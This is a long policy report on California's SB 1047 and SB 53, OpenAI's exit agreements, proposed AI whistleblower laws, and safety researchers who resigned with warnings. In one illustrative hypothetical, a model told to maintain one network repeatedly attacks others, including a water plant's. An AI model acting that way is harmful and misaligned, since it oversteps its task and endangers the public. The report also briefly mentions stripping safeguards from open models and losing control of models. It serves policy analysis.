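Li wrote that the bill required a kill switch in every model above its threshold, and that developers would fear that the programs they had downloaded "will be deleted". An analysis by the California State Assembly rejected this, saying that developers needed to be able to shut down only models they controlled, which excludes copies on other people's computers.

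But the wording was less clear when Li wrote. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a 20 June amendment had limited the duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", while another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Li therefore had some basis for her reading. The legislature removed the ambiguity later that month.

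Even on Li's reading, her prediction of a "death knell to academic AI" went too far, since she acknowledged in the same article that university models were too small for the bill to cover. The bill might still have discouraged companies from releasing their largest models openly, but because of liability more than the kill switch. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If someone then used such a model in an attack, a jury might decide that releasing it had been careless. Li could have made this argument without relying on an ambiguous phrase.

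The four professors also overstated their case. One reason they gave for calling opponents' fears for start-ups false was that the bill "only applies" to models costing over $100 million to train, which was "out of reach for all but the largest startups". But a company could also become responsible for a model by fine-tuning someone else's. The July version already provided for this, and the final text set the cost threshold for fine-tuning at $10 million. A start-up that spent $11 million adapting another company's model, using enough computing power, would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Few companies do this, and Anthropic described fine-tuning on that scale as "rare", so the professors were right about most start-ups, but they should have mentioned the exception in a letter meant to correct other people's account of the bill.

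Their larger predictions are harder to check because the bill never became law. The professors called weakening the bill a "historic mistake" and Li expected the bill to cripple public research, but neither had grounds for much confidence.

### The amendments

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected that the state could sue a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous the first time it was used. It preferred deterrence, in which companies choose their own precautions and are liable if poor ones contribute to a disaster.

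The legislature accepted many of the requests in August:

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Far fewer lawsuits before harm occurs | Limited most fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Agreed |
| Abolish a planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency and created a nine-member board |
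| Fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set it at $10 million, plus a minimum amount of computing |
| No mention of perjury | Agreed |
| No rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Agreed |
| No identity checks on customers buying large amounts of computing | Kept the checks |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |

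On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic (2024)). He described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted.

Brookings thought that limiting lawsuits brought before harm occurs had made the bill much less protective. The threat of a lawsuit after the fact gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage. But Anthropic had a point that a state agency could force every company to adopt the wrong precautions.

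Some of the other amendments addressed objections that were wrong. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned of perjury investigations over misuse that a developer couldn't have foreseen, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been enough for a conviction. The legislature nevertheless changed the standard to "reasonable care" and dropped the perjury clause. Brookings thinks the misreadings probably contributed to the change to the standard, which made the bill somewhat less strict but also gave companies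 a standard that courts had long used.

### Accusations about money

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024) accused Dan Hendrycks of a possible conflict of interest. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for making AI systems safer and had launched publicly that week. The bill required audits, and Pirate Wires wrote that Gray Swan's products seemed suited to providing the data auditors would need.

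Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on the bill and would not sell compliance audits. The *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander valued the stake at about $20 million on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supported the bill, and shares in a new private company are hard to value, but Hendrycks evidently gave up something substantial. He also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares there, again to avoid conflicts.

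The accusation was relevant because Hendrycks was helping to shape a law that could have increased demand for his company's products, even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. Nobody showed that his stake had influenced the bill, but legislators were entitled to know about it, and divesting was the right remedy. Pirate Wires also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that takes extinction risk seriously. This helps explain how people with Hendrycks's views could afford to lobby, but it isn't a reason to think the audits were a bad idea.

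Li had a financial connection too, through World Labs, a start-up worth over $1 billion that she had founded with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was gathering start-ups' signatures against the bill. Lovely complained in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her had mentioned the investment. Fortune did tell readers that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. Even Marcus, who had answered Li point by point, learned of the investment from a reader's comment.

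Anyone can check whether the bill required a kill switch by reading it, so the interests of Li's investors have no bearing on that question. Those interests matter more for her prediction that the bill would cripple research, which most readers could only take on trust. Pelosi had appealed to Li's standing as one of the world's leading AI thinkers. Li may well have believed what she wrote, and there is no evidence that she was speaking for Andreessen Horowitz, but Fortune should have disclosed the connection.

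Other attacks were very little help in judging whether to believe the speaker. After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that "some segments of society" had incentives to pass bad laws by telling science-fiction stories about AI. He didn't identify them or say what they would gain. LeCun attributed the employees' views to inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". But Hinton, who had endorsed their statement, was not inexperienced. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for the position of the 37 signatories at companies opposing the bill, since it could annoy their employers. The employees also turned out to be closer to the truth than LeCun about the speed of progress. Less than two years later, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved.

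### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and so set strict standards for even "the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any future law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's abilities and risks were developing.

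Ng had been making Newsom's second objection for months. Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out small models, almost contradicts the opponents' concern that it would burden small developers. Newsom also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

No one can say how much the experts influenced Newsom. He named none of them in his veto message, and OpenAI, several prominent Democrats and much of Silicon Valley's investment industry also opposed the bill. Ng credited several people for the veto, including Li, who he said had "connected with politicians", and LeCun, but also the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha. The researchers at least gave Newsom respectable reasons for a decision that his state's largest industry wanted.

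### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He asked Li to lead the work with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li, an opponent of SB 1047, therefore helped write the advice for its successor, although the draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, as well as Helen Toner, Miles Brundage and Arvind Narayanan.

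The working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The group acknowledged that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks", but said that California needs to regulate anyway. Ng had welcomed Newsom's demand for evidence as a defeat for science fiction, but the working group interpreted evidence more broadly, to include simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, as well as harms that had already happened. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

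This was a sensible way to handle the disagreement, because publishing information takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely, and the information may help settle who is right. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

### SB 53

Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a second analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

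Li and Russell, who had been on opposite sides over SB 1047, both approved of SB 53 a year later. In a statement published with the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. In supporting it, Russell repeated the 2024 letter's line that California regulates sandwich shops more than AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*).

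They could agree partly because SB 53 does less. It lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The legislature also dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned that under a law requiring only transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic (2025) still endorsed SB 53, saying that AI would keep advancing even if Washington had not agreed on a federal law.

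By September 2026 Wiener wanted more than transparency. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), he and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois called on the frontier AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development that third parties could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, whereas the companies that promised the White House in December to hire outside auditors did so voluntarily.

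## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower bills that followed

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers partly because of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. A group of current and former employees then asked for a "right to warn" the public, and the working group that advised California cited their requests in its report. Members of Congress have since proposed nationwide protections for AI employees.

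### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in *equity* (shares or share-like units), which *vests*, or becomes the employee's property, in stages over several years. Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic, but employees generally regard vested equity as pay they have already received.

OpenAI's termination letter required departing employees to sign a *release of claims* (a promise not to sue the company) within 60 days to keep their vested units. Companies usually offer severance money for such a release, but OpenAI offered only equity the employees had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

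The exit papers also contained a *non-disparagement* clause, which forbade departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It applied even to criticism based on public facts, as Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Under a secrecy clause, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, a detail from the Vox report that the programmer Willison highlighted on his blog. A former employee who praised OpenAI in an interview therefore couldn't disclose that a contract barred them from criticising it.

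Some people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

OpenAI also controlled when anyone could sell. Shares in a private company aren't traded on a stock exchange, so employees mostly depend on *tender offers*, occasional sales that the company organises. When one departing employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept the units but might have waited years to get any money for them. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it complete discretion over who could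 join a tender offer. They also let it cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, which gave current employees a reason to be careful too.

### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the exit agreement. He believed this had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Newspapers valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". Refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he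 joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had known about the agreements because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so couldn't talk about them. "Everyone" may be a slight exaggeration, since Vox found that most people gave in but a few resisted. Still, the secrecy clause evidently kept the agreements hidden for years, because OpenAI said the threat to equity had been in its documents since 2019.

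Vox published its first report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision that allowed it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained documents dated April 2023 that contained the provision and had his signature. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman did know. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is harder to excuse. He told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he had signed a letter containing the 60-day threat.

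On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it had also agreed not to criticise them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. It did not release anyone from confidentiality. It also made no firm promise about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change.

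More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them from theirs. That small number is weak evidence of how many were released, since most people have no reason to announce it.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. The letters prove that OpenAI made the threat, but there is no evidence that OpenAI carried it out. The threat wasn't retaliation in the strict sense, because OpenAI also made it to people who had raised no concerns. For those who signed, it had much the same effect as being punished in advance, without OpenAI having to carry it out.

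Other AI companies had such terms too. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that its standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and wouldn't enforce the old ones. In 2026, Google DeepMind's staff were still objecting to lifetime bans on criticism. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in January 2026 for stating that its contracts can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

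### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

They asked frontier AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
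- to create an anonymous way to report concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A company would find the fourth hardest to accept, because the employee would be the one deciding that the other channels had failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and the group wrote that some of them feared retaliation. Four of the six still worked at OpenAI. The other two had left, but former employees may still hold equity that they can sell only when the company allows it. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only signatory then working at OpenAI or DeepMind who gave his name.

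Critics could fault the letter for saying more about contracts than about dangers. The signatories covered the risks in one sentence, which ranged from inequality to human extinction, and described no particular model or incident, so the letter gave skeptics no new evidence that AI was dangerous. But the signatories still had confidentiality obligations and could hardly have published the details. They may also have found it easier to agree about contracts than about the chance of extinction.

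OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline that had opened in April. Google did not comment.

Signing doesn't appear to have ruined anyone's career. AIWI records that Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Saunders also testified before the Senate in September 2024. But these are accomplished researchers in a field that was short of them, and nobody can check what happened to the six who signed anonymously.

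### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The SEC polices financial markets, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding reports to it. A company can break the rule by imposing a contract that would have this effect, even if the contract never silences anyone. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, including one with an $18 million penalty, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

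No SEC action on the complaint has become public. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have dropped the matter or may still be looking into it. The complaint attracted politicians' attention. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, sent his own questions in August. In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI doubts that the policy's promises against retaliation are legally binding.

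Even a victory at the SEC would have helped only with the contracts, because the SEC protects people who report possible violations of securities law, and releasing an unsafe model doesn't necessarily break that law.

### Why a lawful danger is hard to report

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws limit this, but most protect only reports that the employer has broken the law. These include California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold call the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. Congress has also protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions. New York's law covers more than legal violations too, but none of these broader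 protections applies to an engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco.

To illustrate the problem, Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal. An employee who privately told the government about the model could be fired and have no legal claim.

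They think the law will often lag behind AI in this way, as it did with online file sharing. When Napster opened in 1999, it wasn't clear whether its service was legal. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different methods, and the Supreme Court didn't settle their legal position until 2005.

Tying protection to lawbreaking still makes some sense, because a court can usually decide whether a company broke a law. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a model is dangerous, when some experts put the chance of catastrophe hundreds of times higher than others do.

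### One engineer under four sets of rules

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company runs simulations of a new model. She asks it to maintain one computer network, and it repeatedly attacks other networks, including one that controls a water plant. She thinks releasing the model could seriously injure about 30 people and cause $200 million in damage. The company has followed its published safety framework, and no law forbids the release. She sends her results to a regulator, and the company fires her for it.

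*SB 53* is the only one of the four already in force. It protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Her estimate is below both thresholds, so she probably has no protection. She might have had some if she had reasonably expected 60 injuries, but this part of the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks. The threshold gives a nervous employee a reason to choose the higher of two plausible estimates.

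The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would probably protect her. It covers violations of federal law related to AI and "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of victims. Courts have interpreted these words for decades in cases about federal employees and haven't required a catastrophe. Thirty injuries seem substantial, and her simulations make the danger specific. She would need only a reasonable belief, so she would be protected even if she turned out to be wrong about the model. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

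The bill, however, protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger without defining an appropriate response. If the company had added a filter before the release, its lawyers could argue that it had responded, even if the filter barely worked. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that no other federal whistleblower law contains this phrase, and recommend deleting it. They support the bill, and one of them, Koch, runs AIWI. Their objection is persuasive because the engineer would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company failed to respond appropriately, and the second depends on decisions her managers may never have explained to her.

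The House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced on 15 May 2025, and Bill Sponsor (2025) lists no later action. The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026.

*The defence-bill amendment* would treat her almost the same way. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so an amendment included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, although the original bill already covered independent contractors. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, but both chambers still had to pass a bill and agree on a common text, as MeriTalk reported. Congress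 had not enacted the defence bill by the start of December, so the amendment did not yet protect anyone.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the hardest to apply to her case. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June 2026. It would forbid retaliation against people who report an "AI violation", defined as a violation of federal law. That provision alone wouldn't cover the engineer. But the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" covered by two paragraphs of the statute on federal employees, one of which is the source of the words "substantial and specific danger". A court might conclude that this protects employees of private companies too, or that the paragraphs apply only to government workers and can't help her. The sponsors' own description, *Section-by-Section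 Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), supports the narrower reading because it mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law.

The draft could also leave her worse off. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It isn't clear whether that includes SB 53's whistleblower rules, but a company would have a strong incentive to argue that it does. California's general statute would still apply, because the draft exempts laws that apply to everyone.

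The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026), and the draft has not advanced as a whole. On 23 July its sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, but not whistleblower protection. The bill, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), does include a confidential channel through which any member of the public could tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. The engineer has seen only simulations, so she would have no incident to report. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language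 in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. The bill was still pending in committee in September, according to *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026).

If the engineer had gone to a newspaper instead of a regulator, none of the four would have protected her. Kokotajlo made his disclosure on a public forum, so the bills his case helped inspire would not cover someone who did the same. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the 13 signatories asked in 2024. They admit that US law has no precedent for letting employees go straight to the public.

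### Contracts that deter even when they are void

Under the federal proposals, a company couldn't use a secrecy agreement against someone who made a protected report. This would help an employee who already knew her rights and was willing to be sued. Many others would assume the contract was binding and keep quiet. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad secrecy agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know this.

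OpenAI's agreements are consistent with this finding. Lawyers doubted whether the agreements were valid, yet hundreds of people may have signed them, and the public heard nothing for years. But the signatories also feared for their equity, so they might have kept quiet even if they had known the clause was unenforceable.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and make it illegal to impose such an agreement. This seems the most useful of their proposals because it would make the company, which has lawyers, responsible for knowing the law, rather than an employee who has seven days to find a lawyer.

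### Outside testers, equity and visas

The proposals protect only people whom a company pays. Outsiders do much of the safety testing, and they include academics and evaluators who get access to a model but no pay. If a tester found something embarrassing and the company cut off her access, she would have no claim, because she had never worked for it. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who receives access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Companies could reasonably reply that they need to exclude testers who break the rules, and a court would have to decide whether a tester lost access for that reason or for what she found.

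Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Officials dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it.

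The gap closest to Kokotajlo's case is that the proposals provide for double back pay but don't state whether pay includes equity. Courts have disagreed about similar questions. Median self-reported pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay were out of work for a year and a court counted only the cash, double back pay would be about $557,000, roughly what she would have earned by keeping quiet. If the court also counted the equity, she would get about $1.1 million.

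Vested equity that a company takes back is a separate problem, because it isn't pay for the months after a dismissal. Gitau and colleagues think the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably let an employee recover it. But an employee with most of her savings in the company is unlikely to risk them without more certainty. One sentence in the bill naming the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation would remove the doubt.

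Many AI researchers in the United States are also on visas that depend on their employer. If they lose their job, they may have to leave the country long before a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful. The proposals don't mention immigration status.

### What employers fear

One of employers' two main worries about laws like these is the loss of trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, accept that a law drawn too broadly could let a disgruntled employee take secrets to a competitor. The bill addresses this by protecting only reports made to officials, Congress, or people inside the company with the authority to act. The risk to trade secrets is a good reason not to protect reports to journalists, at least when those reports contain technical details.

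The other worry is unfounded reports. An honest employee can be wrong, and the company then has to spend time answering a regulator. A dishonest one who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first and claim retaliation later. Some of the proposed improvements would make such a claim easier. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California already does for some complaints. A company with good records could still win, but it might have to go to court to do so. Without the presumption, an employee must show that her report contributed to the dismissal. This standard is fairly low, but the evidence is usually in the employer's files. The same problem makes it harder to judge OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

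By mid-2025, industry had barely opposed the federal bill. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower rules. One reason may be that such laws don't require a company to test, delay or change anything.

The words "substantial and specific" would exclude many weak reports, but probably also some of the concerns that started the campaign. Bullock and Arnold expect fears of "highly speculative future harms" would get no protection. The engineer can point to a model, a test and a water plant, but a colleague who told the same regulator that AI research in general was heading towards a loss of human control would have much less to point to, and the company could probably fire him for saying so.

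## Resigning to speak, and signing letters while employed

The whistleblower bills would give little help to a researcher who thinks AI research in general is heading for disaster but can't point to a dangerous model or a broken law. Some researchers in that position have resigned to speak freely. Others have kept their jobs and signed letters alongside hundreds of colleagues.

### Hinton, Sharma and Hitzig

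Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. The New York Times reported on 1 May that he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers of AI. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He also worried about fake pictures and text, lost jobs, and what "bad actors" might do with the technology. The same day he corrected the impression that he had left to criticise Google. He thought the company had acted very responsibly, but he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how his words would affect it. He also told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

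Hinton gave up less than a younger researcher would have, and he was already famous. Politicians still want to hear from him. Senator Sanders arranged for him to take part in the Senate briefing on 16 September 2026, along with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

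In February 2026 two less famous researchers resigned within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted his farewell letter on 9 February. He wrote that "the world is in peril", from a series of connected crises as well as from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not say which actions he meant.

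Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and explained in a New York Times essay that she did so because she had "deep reservations" about its advertising plans. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that a company selling advertisements could come to use this knowledge to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising itself.

Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) put both departures, along with those of two xAI co-founders who had quit that week, under a headline about the world being in peril. Only Sharma had used those words. Hitzig objected to a business decision that outsiders can follow, since anyone can see whether ChatGPT shows advertisements and what OpenAI promises about them, whereas Sharma's complaint gave outsiders nothing to check. Counting such people together makes a trend look stronger than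 it is, because they would not all have endorsed one another's reasons.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on *pretraining* for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, and he did not work on safety.

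In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

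The first post had more than 100 million views overnight, and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", reached about 6 million, and Sharma's about 1 million. The blogger paddo, who gives these figures in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), credits the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. Their support probably helped, but the Hugging Face breach had also frightened people that summer, and a similar post a year earlier might have gone almost unnoticed.

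Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had equity in OpenAI.

He also said in that interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought Anthropic sometimes justified its speed with "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. His accusation was therefore narrower than many readers must have assumed. He considered the race itself irresponsible, and he was not reporting misconduct by a particular manager or a skipped test.

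### What Anthropic answered

Companies usually say little when a researcher leaves with a warning, but this time Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The company's official statement was about the strength of its safeguards.

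Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo quotes both the essay and the remark, and argues that Amodei agrees only with the diagnosis. Coxon had written that the world might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he wanted Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

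paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first half is unfair, since a chief executive weeks from a stock market listing takes a risk when he sides with a man who says the product could kill everyone. The second half is harder to dismiss. Coxon objected that each company keeps going because it trusts itself more than the others, and Amodei's plan still depends on people trusting Anthropic.

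### The sceptics

Coxon's critics mostly questioned how much he knew and who had helped him. He says he was at Anthropic for four months, which fits the vesting rule he described, but some accounts suggest less. paddo repeats a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who put it at six weeks. Fortune's headline over an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, erred in the other direction, with three years "at the lab", a figure that covers both companies.

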